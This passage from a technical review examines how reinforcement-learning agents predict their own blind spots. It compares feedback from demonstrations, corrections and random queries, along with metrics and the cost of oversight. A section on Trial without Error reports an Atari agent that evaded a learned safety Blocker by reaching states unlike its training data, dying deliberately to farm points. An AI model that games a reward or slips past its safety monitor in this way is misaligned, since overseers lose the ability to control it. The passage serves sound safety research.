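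Balancing the data may be unnecessary if a threshold is chosen afterward. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of balancing methods, describes a 2022 result for logistic regression in which balancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in clinical prediction models, where balancing hardly improved ranking and often made the predicted probabilities much worse. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained all their predictors on balanced data, so their results cannot show whether balancing helped.

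The paper describes choosing the threshold as calibration, but moving a threshold doesn't change the scores. If blind spots make up 10% of the data, a score of 0.8 corresponds to only about a 0.31 probability of a blind spot. An engineer who wants to weigh the risk against the burden of asking a question has to convert the scores to probabilities first.

### How a wrong share moves the threshold

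Suppose there are 200 held-back observations. If Dawid-Skene estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots, the threshold is set just below the 20th highest score, and the predictor flags 20 observations. If the estimate is 4%, the predictor flags 8. If 20 of the 200 are in fact blind spots, the predictor misses at least 12 of them with the 4% estimate, however well the forest ranks the observations.

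The held-back data cannot reveal this mistake, because the threshold step uses only their scores. True labels allow a better method. *EqC* (2026), a paper on failure detection for robots, chooses its alarm threshold on 10% of the recorded runs and tests it on the other 90%. One of its rules for choosing the threshold maximises the share of failures that raise an alarm minus the share of successes that do. This method requires runs with known outcomes. People can usually see whether a robot completed its task, but they cannot confirm in the same way that an observation is safe.

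The matched share also doesn't determine how often the agent will ask for help, because each held-back observation counts only once in the share, while the agent may return to some observations constantly. If the agent spends half its time in the flagged 10%, it will ask at half of all steps.

### Precision, recall and F1

The two shares that F1 combines are precision, the share of flagged observations that are blind spots, and recall, the share of blind spots that the predictor flags:

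F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The following table shows these measures for the 200 observations, 20 of which are blind spots, when the forest ranks every blind spot above every safe observation.

| Estimated share | Flagged | Blind spots found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 8 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 60 | 20 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |

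F1 is higher for the predictor that misses 12 blind spots than for the one that finds all 20 and raises 40 false alarms. Most people would choose the second for a car approaching ambulances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors give precision and recall equal weight, and suggest a different threshold where errors are worse than questions.

F1 also depends on how common blind spots are. A predictor that flags every observation scores 0.18 if 10% of observations are blind spots and 0.67 if half are. Scores under the strict and lenient oracles are therefore hard to compare, since the strict oracle creates many more blind spots.

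In the games, experimenters can compute the true labels because the program that plays the oracle can judge the agent's action in every real state. On a real road, a person can judge only a sample of these states. Some correctly predicted blind spots will therefore be counted as false alarms because the sample missed their dangerous state, and the measured precision will be too low.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues report F1 separately for observations that received feedback and for unseen ones. The first score mainly reflects how well the label aggregation worked, and the second how well the forest generalises. In Catcher, for example, with judged random states and the lenient oracle, F1 was 0.825 on seen observations and 0.700 on unseen ones. Testing on unseen observations can be a weak check, however, because neighbouring steps of one run produce almost identical observations. Holding out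 whole runs is a stricter test, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses it for its failure monitors.

When comparing aggregation methods, Ramakrishnan and colleagues weight each observation by how often the agent visits it. This makes sense because a frequent mistake matters more than a rare one. But if one blind spot accounts for 80% of the agent's visits to blind spots, a predictor that finds only that one has a weighted recall of 0.8, even if it misses 19 others. Rare blind spots therefore need a separate check, especially if they are the most dangerous.

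### Ranking without a threshold

A poor F1 score may mean that the forest ranks observations badly or that the threshold is in the wrong place. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures only the ranking. The curve plots the share of blind spots flagged against the share of safe observations flagged as the threshold falls. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot scores higher than a randomly chosen safe observation, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Converting the scores to probabilities, as described above, does not change the AUC because it keeps the scores in the same order.

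*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) separates ranking from threshold in the same way for monitors that predict whether a robot will fail at a task. On recorded runs of real robot arms, a monitor fitted once and never updated had an AUC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.536 after a switch to a new task or a new version of the policy. Changing the threshold cannot fix a ranking that close to chance. Blind spots also depend on the policy, so an engineer who updates the policy needs to test the predictor again.

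A good AUC can also have a trivial explanation. Jadhav and colleagues found that in one set of simulated tasks, elapsed time alone would catch every failure with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, because failing runs continued until the time limit. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest recorded run for each task, elapsed time ranked failures no better than chance. In Catcher, the obvious trivial rule is to flag every fruit on the right half of the screen. Comparing the forest with that rule would show how much the forest has learned beyond where the bad fruit falls.

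When blind spots are rare, even a predictor that ranks observations well can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 observations are blind spots, and the threshold flags 90% of the blind spots and 10% of the safe observations. The predictor then flags 9 blind spots and 99 safe observations, so only 8% of its flags are correct. *Foresight* (2026), on failure detection in robot manipulation, supplements the AUC with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Balanced accuracy would be 90% in this example, so, like the AUC, it would not reveal that most flags are wrong.

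Small samples also limit how precisely a monitor can be evaluated. For one real-robot task with 14 recorded failures, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports an AUC of 0.70 for its best monitor. The interval runs from 0.49 to 0.90, so the monitor's ranking could be anywhere from chance to very good.

### A trial run with the oracle

The predictor is useful only if it makes the agent ask at the right moments, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues also run the agent in the altered game with the oracle available. At each observation the predictor flags, the agent asks the oracle for the best action, takes it and returns to its own policy. They record the reward and the percentage of steps on which the agent asks, and compare the results with those of an agent that never asks and one that always asks.

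In Flappy Bird with the lenient oracle, an agent with a predictor trained on corrections earned a reward of −125 and asked for help at 14% of steps. An agent that never asked earned −316 and one that always asked earned 12.7, so the predictor closed 58% of the gap between those two.

Whether this is a good result depends on the penalty for asking. Let C be the total penalty for asking at every step of a run, and suppose all runs last equally long. Always asking then scores 12.7 − C, and the agent with the predictor scores −125 − 0.14C. Always asking is better until C reaches about 161 points, nearly 13 times what the oracle scores in a run. The agent with the predictor does best from there until about 1,360 points, above which never asking is best.

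In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the score for each step that an expert controls. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, and they combine the results for several values of α up to 1. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control scores about zero. In Flappy Bird, zero would still be far better than −125, so this range of penalties is too narrow for a game in which one mistake reduces the reward by 100.

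Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not compare their blind-spot predictor with an agent that asks for help at random. An agent that asks at 14% of steps gets 14% of its actions from an expert, which may help even if the moments are badly chosen. Danesh and colleagues did include a random agent in their experiments, and across 19 simulated environments it often did as well as more complex methods or better. Those methods had to learn when to ask without contact with the expert. A blind-spot predictor learns from the oracle's feedback, so it may well do better than asking at random, which could be tested by comparing it with a random agent that asks equally often.

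### Why F1 and reward can disagree

F1 and reward measure different things. In one Catcher experiment, a predictor with an F1 of 0.13 on seen observations earned a reward of 44.9, while another with an F1 of 0.63 earned −9.7 because its threshold was too high.

F1 penalises every false alarm, but a false alarm can raise the reward. For example, while a bad fruit is still high above the paddle, the observation is safe under the lenient oracle, so flagging it as a blind spot lowers F1. In the trial run, though, the flag makes the agent query the oracle, which moves the paddle away, so the agent never reaches the dangerous position. F1 also weights missed blind spots equally or by how often the agent visits them, whereas more harmful mistakes lower the reward more.

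A high reward doesn't prove that the predictor recognises danger. The oracle supplies the best action whenever the agent asks, so the agent also gains points where its own action would have been acceptable. Counting serious mistakes separately, such as how often the paddle is under a bad fruit, would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding them.

F1 also counts a flag as correct when it comes too late, such as when the paddle is already under the bad fruit. Research on robot failures has the same problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if a warning comes at any point in the run, and reports the time of the first warning separately. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) adds an early detection rate, which gives credit only for alarms no later than the moment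 of failure. But by then the oracle may be unable to help, so the useful deadline for a blind-spot predictor is the last step at which the oracle's action can still prevent the harm.

### Signs of failure and how to test for them

If the agent rarely asks for help and does no better than one that never asks, the predictor probably misses the hazard. In Flappy Bird, an agent using one predictor asked at 5% of steps and scored −373, worse than the −316 for never asking. This can happen when the feedback contains no examples from the dangerous region, either because an oracle corrected the agent before it got there or because a skilled demonstrator avoided it.

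An ordinary trial run may not reveal that the predictor lacks feedback near a hazard if the agent usually starts far from danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that agents trained on corrections in Catcher lost reward when they began a task close to a blind spot, because the predictor had no information about that part of the game. Some test runs should therefore start close to a blind spot, for instance with the paddle one or two units away from a falling bad fruit. With a real car, this requires a closed track and a harmless stand-in for the hazard. Recording the predictor's scores as well as its flags helps explain why it missed a hazard. Low scores near the hazard suggest missing feedback, while high scores just under the threshold suggest that the threshold is too high.

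The same gap has appeared on a physical robot. In the task with 14 failures, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* detected all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise. Operators stopped failing attempts early, so only 9 to 14% of the recorded frames came after the failure began, compared with 64 to 66% in simulation. The small number of attempts does not fully explain the weak results, because simulated datasets cut down to the same size still gave a median AUC of 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.60 and 0.70 on the robot. More recordings that end equally early may therefore help little.

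Flagging nearly everything is the opposite failure. It is easy to overlook because the agent then gets almost as much reward as one that always asks, but it is visible in the share of steps on which the agent asks a question. The cause may be harmless action mismatches that Dawid-Skene mislabeled as blind spots, or a hazard unrelated to anything the agent perceives. To find out, one can run the agent where its policy is known to be right, such as the left half of the Catcher screen, where every question is a false alarm. An AUC near 0.5 on observations labeled by the oracle suggests uninformative features or bad labels, and changing the threshold will not fix either.

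If the AUC is high but the trial run goes badly, the threshold is the first thing to check. One can repeat the trial at several thresholds and plot the reward against the share of steps at which the agent asks a question. If some point on that curve is satisfactory, the forest is usable and the estimated share of blind spots was wrong.

A better estimate of the share requires many judged observations. If the oracle thoroughly examines 50 observations and finds 5 blind spots, the 95% interval for the true share is about 3% to 22%, or 7 to 44 flags among 200 observations. Jadhav and colleagues had the same problem with real robots, where five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. Choosing the threshold directly from trial runs avoids estimating the share, but some of those runs must start close to the hazard, and the final score must come from a separate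 set of runs.

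## What demonstrations and corrections each reveal and hide

During a demonstration, the agent observes the real-world states that a competent person reaches. During corrections, it observes the states its own policy reaches until the oracle stops it. Once the agent works without a supervisor and asks for help only when its predictor flags a state, it may reach states that neither kind of feedback covered. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trace most of the differences between their predictors to this problem.

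### Where each kind of feedback leads

When a bad fruit falls in Catcher, the demonstrator moves the paddle away at once, so every recorded state has the paddle at a distance from the fruit. A corrected agent heads for the fruit, as it learned to do in the simulator. The lenient oracle lets it approach for a while, because a step towards a distant fruit is easy to undo, and stops it when the next step would be dangerous. The agent takes the oracle's step away, then returns to its own policy and heads for the fruit again. Corrections therefore label states much closer to the danger than demonstrations do, but the oracle still keeps the agent out of the worst states, in which the paddle is directly under a bad fruit.

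In Flappy Bird, too, a demonstrator flies low near copper pipes from the start, while a corrected agent flies somewhat higher before the oracle intervenes. The feedback from corrections therefore includes heights that the agent is likely to reach when it flies alone.

In Catcher, these gaps leave some observations without labels and can also make a dangerous one look safe. Good fruit also falls on the right half of the screen, and both the demonstrator and the agent move under it. The agent cannot perceive the type of fruit, so the observation "paddle directly under a fruit on the right" receives labels from these catches. Unless a bad fruit happens to start right above the paddle, all of its labels come from good fruit. The list for this observation might hold twenty 0s and no 1, and label aggregation would then make it look very safe, although it is the most dangerous observation in the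 game. A careful demonstrator or supervisor keeps the paddle away from bad fruit, which prevents the only encounters that could have produced a 1.

### Blind-spot prediction in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues report the following F1 scores in Catcher, for observations with feedback ("seen") and without ("unseen").

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
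|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states with judgement | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states with comparison | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With the strict oracle, predictors trained on random states are almost perfect, while those trained on demonstrations, reviewed demonstrations or corrections all score between 0.45 and 0.49. Their scores are similar because the three methods collect almost the same data. The strict oracle stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, so a corrected run follows the demonstrator's path. The oracle also rejects nearly every action that differs from its own, so a review changes few labels.

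Scores near 0.46 are poor for this task. If about half of the observations are blind spots under the strict oracle and all observations count equally, a predictor that flags every one scores 0.67.

With the lenient oracle, a corrected agent can go further before the oracle stops it. Corrections then do much better than either kind of demonstration, scoring 0.52 on unseen observations, compared with 0.27 for plain demonstrations and 0.15 for reviewed ones. The demonstrator plays the same way under both oracles, so the labels from plain demonstrations do not depend on the oracle. The score for plain demonstrations falls from 0.48 to 0.27 only because the definition of an acceptable action changes. The remaining blind spots lie close to the bad fruit, where the demonstrator does not go.

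Reviewing the mismatches makes the score even worse. Since the demonstrator stays far from bad fruit, most of the agent's differing actions are harmless, and the review changes their labels from 1 (unacceptable) to 0 (acceptable). Few 1s remain, so the Dawid-Skene step underestimates the share of blind spots and the predictor's threshold is too high.

With either kind of demonstration, the classifier has a lower F1 score on seen observations than on unseen ones under the lenient oracle, which is unusual. One likely reason is that the demonstrator visits few blind spots, and F1 tends to fall as blind spots become rarer. The misleading 0s from good fruit probably also lower the score, because they affect the observations that received feedback.

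The random conditions help separate the effect of the states from the effect of false alarms, and in this game the choice of states clearly matters more than the accuracy of the labels. Changing from demonstrations to random states, while still comparing actions, raises the lenient score on unseen observations from 0.27 to 0.83. Replacing comparison with the oracle's judgement, which removes the false alarms, lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.70 on random states and from 0.27 to 0.15 on demonstrations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not explain why comparison does better than judgement on random states.

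### Reward in Flappy Bird

The trial runs in Flappy Bird test whether the predictors help the agent act. For each oracle below, the last column gives the share of the reward gap that each predictor closed, where the gap is the difference in reward between never asking and always asking.

| Agent | Strict: reward | Steps asked | Gap closed | Lenient: reward | Steps asked | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
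| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 100% | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | 0% | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | 36% | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | 51% | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |

The agent scores highest under both oracles when it learns from corrections. With the lenient oracle, it then gains about 13.6 points over never asking for every percentage point of steps on which it asks, compared with 5.6 when it learns from plain demonstrations and 3.3 when it always asks.

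Even so, no predictor comes close to the reward for always asking. The best one falls 138 points short, more than the 100-point penalty for flying high near a copper pipe. An agent with this predictor avoids many of the heavily penalized mistakes but is not safe to run unsupervised near copper pipes.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. For plain demonstrations, the strict and lenient columns are effectively two runs of the same experiment, since the demonstrator, the labels and the help during the trial are the same in both. Their rewards still differ by about 11 points. This is only one pair of results, but it suggests that the 4-point difference between corrections and reviewed demonstrations under the strict oracle means little. Under the lenient oracle, the agent loses 187 points when someone reviews the demonstrations, which is probably too much to be chance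 variation.

### Why reviewing the demonstrations made the agent worse

The review uses the oracle's judgement to replace labels that may be wrong. The oracle measures a mistake by how much reward the action would lose if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. This is a problem because this agent does not act that well.

Suppose a bad fruit is falling at position 8 and the paddle is at position 5. The demonstrator steps left to 4, while the agent would have stepped right to 6. In the review, the lenient oracle accepts the step to 6 because a good player could still turn back from there, so the label changes to 0. But when the agent plays alone, it continues from 6 to 7 and then to 8. Every step except perhaps the last would be acceptable if a good player took over afterwards, but the agent stays in control. The predictor should signal that the agent needs help at 7, but the demonstrations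 never included a bad fruit that close to the paddle.

With plain demonstrations, the label for the first step stays 1, so the agent asks for help there and at each later step where it would act differently from the demonstrator. These false alarms keep it on the demonstrator's path, among states similar to those in its data, and away from states where its predictor lacks data.

Even a poor predictor can provide this protection. The Catcher predictor with an F1 of only 0.13 learned from optimal demonstrations and had an AUC of 0.6, not much better than chance. The agent still came fairly close to the optimal reward while asking for help at 29% of steps. It did well because it asked often on the side of the screen where bad fruit falls. This behavior would be much less useful if the oracle were slow to answer or if harmless mismatches occurred everywhere.

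In Flappy Bird, the demonstrator flew low at the start of the approach to the pipes, where the agent would have flown higher. The lenient oracle reviewed this difference and judged it acceptable, so the agent did not ask, kept climbing and received the large penalty for flying high near copper pipes.

This explains why reviewed demonstrations gave so little protection. It does not explain why the agent, which received the best action at 5% of steps, scored 57 points less than one that never asked for help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not explain the extra loss. Isolated good actions may have done harm because the agent returned to its own policy after each one. The best action for an expert who will keep flying low may leave the bird badly placed for an agent that is about to climb. Help may also have kept the bird in the air longer, giving it more time to collect penalties.

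The reviewer could avoid the problem by judging what would happen if the agent kept control until the end of the run, instead of judging only its next action. In the Catcher example, the step from 5 to 6 would then keep its label of 1, because it leads to a collision under the agent's policy. A recording of somebody else's demonstration does not show how the agent would behave later, so the reviewer would probably need a simulation of the agent continuing from that point.

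### Carrying a correction forward

Corrections work less well when the agent starts a task in a state the oracle had always kept it away from. For this reason, corrections led to a lower reward than plain demonstrations in Catcher with the lenient oracle, although the agent asked for help less often.

To confirm the cause, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the oracle label the agent's actions without stopping it. The agent moved under bad fruit and received the missing unacceptable labels, and its predictor then led to much better rewards. This shows that the oracle's steering had been hiding useful information. The procedure isn't usable outside a game, though, because with a real car it would mean letting the collision happen.

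Their first remedy is to predict what the agent would have encountered if the oracle had not intervened. They use the usual corrections, including the replacement actions, to estimate a transition model, which gives the likely next observation after a given observation and action. Whenever the oracle rejects an action, they use the model to predict the next few observations under the agent's own policy and add an "unacceptable" label to each.

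For example, the oracle stops the paddle at position 6 because a bad fruit is falling at position 8. The model predicts that the agent would have moved to 7 and then to 8, with the fruit a little lower each time. Both predicted observations receive a 1, though the paddle never reached either position.

The model can make such predictions partly because of the same ambiguity that causes the blind spot. Good and bad fruit look the same to the agent and fall in the same way, so when the agent moves under good fruit, it also learns how the paddle and bad fruit would move. This would work less well if the hidden feature also changed the motion. For instance, an ambulance may approach faster than a large white car, so a model trained mostly on white cars would predict the ambulance's position badly.

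With the added labels, the Catcher agent earned about as much reward as it did after the dangerous procedure without steering, and the oracle could still intervene during data collection. In Flappy Bird, the labels brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks.

The risk is that the agent flags safe situations too. Suppose a supervisor makes the car pull over for an ambulance, and the model predicts the next ten observations as if the car had kept driving. In the last few, the ambulance has passed and the road is empty. If the agent adds a 1 to "empty road", it may later ask for help on every empty road.

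With corrections, the Dawid-Skene step treats a single label of 1 as proof of a blind spot. This is useful for the observation directly under a fruit, where one predicted 1 can outweigh twenty 0s from good fruit. But a wrongly predicted 1 would outweigh the 0s just as easily, so it would be safer to give predicted labels their own error rate.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a little over-flagging because it makes the agent more cautious. They carry each label only a few steps forward and suggest that labels could decay with distance over longer sequences. If there is too little real-world data to estimate a transition model, they suggest using the simulator's dynamics instead. They expect the model to be hard to estimate when observations have many dimensions, as camera images do, and propose predicting a simpler summary of the observation.

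### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The second remedy is for an engineer who already has demonstrations but lacks feedback near the danger. It keeps the demonstrations and adds a limited session in which the agent acts and the oracle corrects it. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a fixed 250 labels from demonstrations and added increasing numbers from corrections. In Flappy Bird, they started with 1,000 labels from demonstrations. They used plain demonstrations because the reviewed ones had done so badly.

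Adding corrections considerably improved both F1 on seen observations and the reward in the trial runs in Catcher, and it also improved the reward in Flappy Bird. Part of the reason is that corrections contain no harmless mismatches, so the Dawid-Skene step can more easily separate safe observations from blind spots. Corrections also come from states that the agent's own policy reaches.

These experiments do not show how much the old demonstrations contributed. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also carried forward the unacceptable labels from the corrections, so the improvement may come from the corrections, the predicted labels or both. They compared demonstrations plus corrections with demonstrations alone, but not with the same number of corrections alone. Someone who already has demonstrations has good reason to add corrections, but the results do not show that someone with no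 data should collect both.

To combine the two kinds of data, one could treat demonstrations and corrections as two observers, each with its own table of error rates, as in Dawid and Skene's original method. A single table would understate the reliability of the corrections and overstate that of the demonstrations.

### A similar comparison for side effects

Kamar, one of the blind-spot researchers, also worked on a series of studies comparing several of the same kinds of feedback for teaching an agent to avoid side effects. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) describe an agent that uses feedback to estimate a penalty for each action in each state, then replans. Completing the task remains its main objective, but it may accept a limited loss in performance, called the slack, to reduce the penalties. A longer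 paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), concludes that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases, and that these biases affect which side effects the agent identifies.

The 2022 journal version by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives the fullest account. One of its two environments is a simulated driving task on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent loses 2 points for each move at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5 points, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. An agent that does not know about the penalties drives fast everywhere, even through a puddle near a pedestrian, where it loses 1 point fewer for the move but incurs the 10-point penalty. In the other environment, the agent must push a box to its destination as quickly as possible, but pushing it over certain surfaces causes a mild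 or severe side effect, with the same two penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues created five versions of each environment and averaged the results over 100 trials.

They compared these sources of information about the penalties:

| Source | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen state and action |
| Strict approval | Whether a randomly chosen action has any side effect |
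| Lenient approval | Whether a randomly chosen action has a severe side effect |
| Corrections | Which of its actions a watching person rejects, and an acceptable replacement |
| Demonstrations | Where its action differs from the person's |
| Exploration | The penalty after each action it tries in a simulator |

Demonstrations led to a lower penalty than no feedback, but the penalty did not always become low as the number of labels increased. They contained too few examples of harmful actions and none from places the demonstrator had not visited. Corrections reduced the penalty with relatively few labels. Random queries and strict approval also reduced it substantially after 500 labels, but lenient approval left the mild side effects because it did not flag them to the agent.

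This agrees with the results for blind spots. In both cases, a competent demonstrator avoids the situations the agent needs to learn about, corrections are more informative, and random states give wide coverage.

However, the oracle's steering did much less harm in the side-effect studies, perhaps because each side effect in those tasks follows immediately from the action that causes it. When a person stops the car at a puddle, the label belongs to the state in which the splash would have happened, so the steering hides no later, more dangerous states. In Catcher, the oracle stops the agent before the collision, and the most dangerous states come after that point.

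The driving agent also needs very little coverage. It learns the penalty from three features: its speed, whether there is a puddle and whether there is a pedestrian nearby. Each has two values, so there are at most eight combinations. Because location is not a feature, a correction at one puddle applies to every puddle on the map. Predicting blind spots in Catcher requires finer distinctions, because the distance between paddle and fruit determines whether a mistake is still easy to undo.

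Results from exploration also support collecting feedback on the agent's own path. Saisubramanian and colleagues had the agent take random actions with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise follow its original policy. Exploration covered the smallest part of the map, mostly around the agent's usual route. Yet in box-pushing with unavoidable side effects, it reduced the penalty about as well as random queries, and all three levels of exploration performed similarly. Wide coverage is less important if the agent has good information about the places it will go. But this kind of exploration requires a simulator that already contains the side effects, so it cannot find a hazard that the simulator's designers overlooked.

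Although demonstrations are sometimes the weakest choice, they did as well as the other methods except strict approval when every route in the box-pushing task crossed a harmful surface. Strict approval did worse because it marks mild and severe side effects alike, so the agent cannot tell which route does less damage. Demonstrations may have done better here because the demonstrator could no longer avoid harmful surfaces. A demonstrator who crosses the less harmful one shows the agent which route to prefer. The agent can also be unable to use a demonstration, for example if the person takes a detour longer than the agent's slack allows.

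Most of these experiments gave the agent the features it needed to recognise side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested agents without those features, which is much closer to the problem of blind spots. The box-pushing agent could then learn only from whether it was pushing the box, and the driving agent only from its speed. Both became worse at avoiding side effects. With speed as its only feature, the driving agent has to assign the same penalty to driving fast on a dry road and through a puddle, so it can only slow down everywhere or nowhere, however much feedback it receives.

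When one of the agent's states stands for several real ones, they propose using the expected penalty. This is reasonable for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, such as wet pedestrians and dirty rugs, and they restrict their method to these. But the expected penalty would hide the rare hazards that the definition of a blind spot is meant to cover. If one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance and driving on carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty at each white vehicle is 0.01, and a car that minimises its total cost will hardly ever slow down.

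## What the feedback costs

Corrections led to better predictors than demonstrations in several of the game experiments, but an hour of corrections may be harder for a person to give. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call corrections expensive because somebody has to monitor the agent constantly, and they expect demonstrations to be easier to obtain because the person only has to perform the task. Both claims are assumptions, since a program supplied all the feedback in their experiments and they measured no human time or effort. They set budgets by number of labels, and labels from demonstrations and corrections count equally.

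### Where the effort goes

| Cost | Demonstrations | Reviewed demonstrations | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per label | One label per step while the person performs the task | The same, plus a judgement for each mismatch | One label per step while the person watches |
| Attention | As much as the task requires | The same, then a review at the person's own pace | Continuous, often with nothing to do |
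| Equipment and skill | Controls that record the person's actions, and the skill to do the task | The same, plus a recording that shows the real state | A way to stop the agent in time, and enough skill to choose a safe action |
| Risk | The person's own mistakes | The person's own mistakes | The agent's mistakes, if the stop comes late |
| Delay | The lag in the person's own actions | The same lag, but none in the review | The time between the agent's error and the stop |

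Demonstrations and corrections each produce one label per action the agent chooses. A review adds time in proportion to the number of mismatches. In an invented example, if 200 of a session's 1,000 separate situations have a mismatch and judging each mismatch takes five seconds, the review takes about 17 minutes.

The extra effort also depends on what people are already doing. A delivery company whose drivers are on the road anyway can record demonstrations for little more than the price of the equipment. But a self-driving car under test often has a safety driver who takes over when necessary, and recording those takeovers also takes little extra effort. Demonstrations clearly take less extra effort than corrections only where people already perform the task and nobody yet supervises the agent.

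It is hard to collect corrections without having someone watch the agent constantly. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods that learn from interventions generally still rely on the operator to monitor the agent, decide when to take over and carry out the correction. The paper's own system trains a second agent to do these jobs and keeps the person as a backup.

### How many labels a rare danger demands

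Most feedback consists of acceptable labels, which are weak evidence. Suppose the dangerous variant makes up a share q of the visits to an observation, and the person objects whenever it appears. The probability that n visits all look safe is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

The number of visits needed to bring this below 5% grows quickly as the danger becomes rarer:

| Share of visits that are dangerous | Visits needed |
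|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When q is small, the number of visits is about 3/q. The visits have to be separate encounters, not successive steps of one encounter. Each blind spot still has a 5% chance of being missed, so if the agent has 100 blind spots with a dangerous share of 1%, about five of them will look safe after 299 visits each.

If Catcher has ten paddle positions, ten horizontal fruit positions and ten heights, it has 1,000 observations. The largest budget in the experiments, 50,000 simulated labels, would give each observation 50 labels if they were spread evenly, enough to find dangers that appear in at least about 6% of visits. Finding dangers that appear in 1% of visits would take 299,000 labels, and more in practice because visits are never spread evenly.

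Generalising over features can greatly reduce the number of visits needed. Suppose the car has 50 observations of large white vehicles, at different distances and angles, and for each observation 1% of the vehicles are ambulances. It takes 299 visits to have a 95% chance of meeting an ambulance, so checking each observation separately takes 14,950 visits. If the predictor treats the observations as one group, 299 visits in total are enough, or about six per observation.

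The saving disappears if the danger is confined to a small part of the group. If ambulances appear in only one of the 50 observations, again in 1% of visits, only 0.02% of visits to the whole group are dangerous, and it takes about 15,000 visits to find one. The saving also disappears when the dangerous cases have no perceptible feature in common, as with the unmarked police cars. Even with perfect generalisation, somebody has to meet the danger at least once. If one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, the car needs about 3,000 encounters with such vehicles to meet one.

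### The price of watching Pong

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used an experiment with three Atari games to calculate how much human labour oversight requires. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about the first four and a half hours of an agent's training, an overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over, with the game running at full speed.

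Saunders and colleagues chose which events counted as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseers had to recognise danger but didn't have to play well. The researchers contrast this with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the loss.

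The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. An earlier version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

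The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. In this case, spending 20 minutes on existing labels probably helped far more than collecting new ones would have.

To estimate the labour for other tasks, Saunders and colleagues use the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

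where C is the overseer's total time, t the time per observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives about 4.4 hours, with something to block roughly every two minutes.

ρ was low at first because the agent was still early in training. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, an overseer would wait 22 hours between catastrophes and need 110 days of round-the-clock watching to collect 120 of them. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimate that oversight would take at least a year.

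An agent trained in a simulator already does most things well, so it is more like the experienced Pong player than the beginner. One advantage for labelling is that its policy stays fixed during the feedback, so its mistakes don't become rarer as someone collects them. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need about 11 hours for the 50,000 labels in Catcher and under four minutes for the 250 demonstration labels that Ramakrishnan and colleagues later combined with corrections. Both times are short, but they are for small games.

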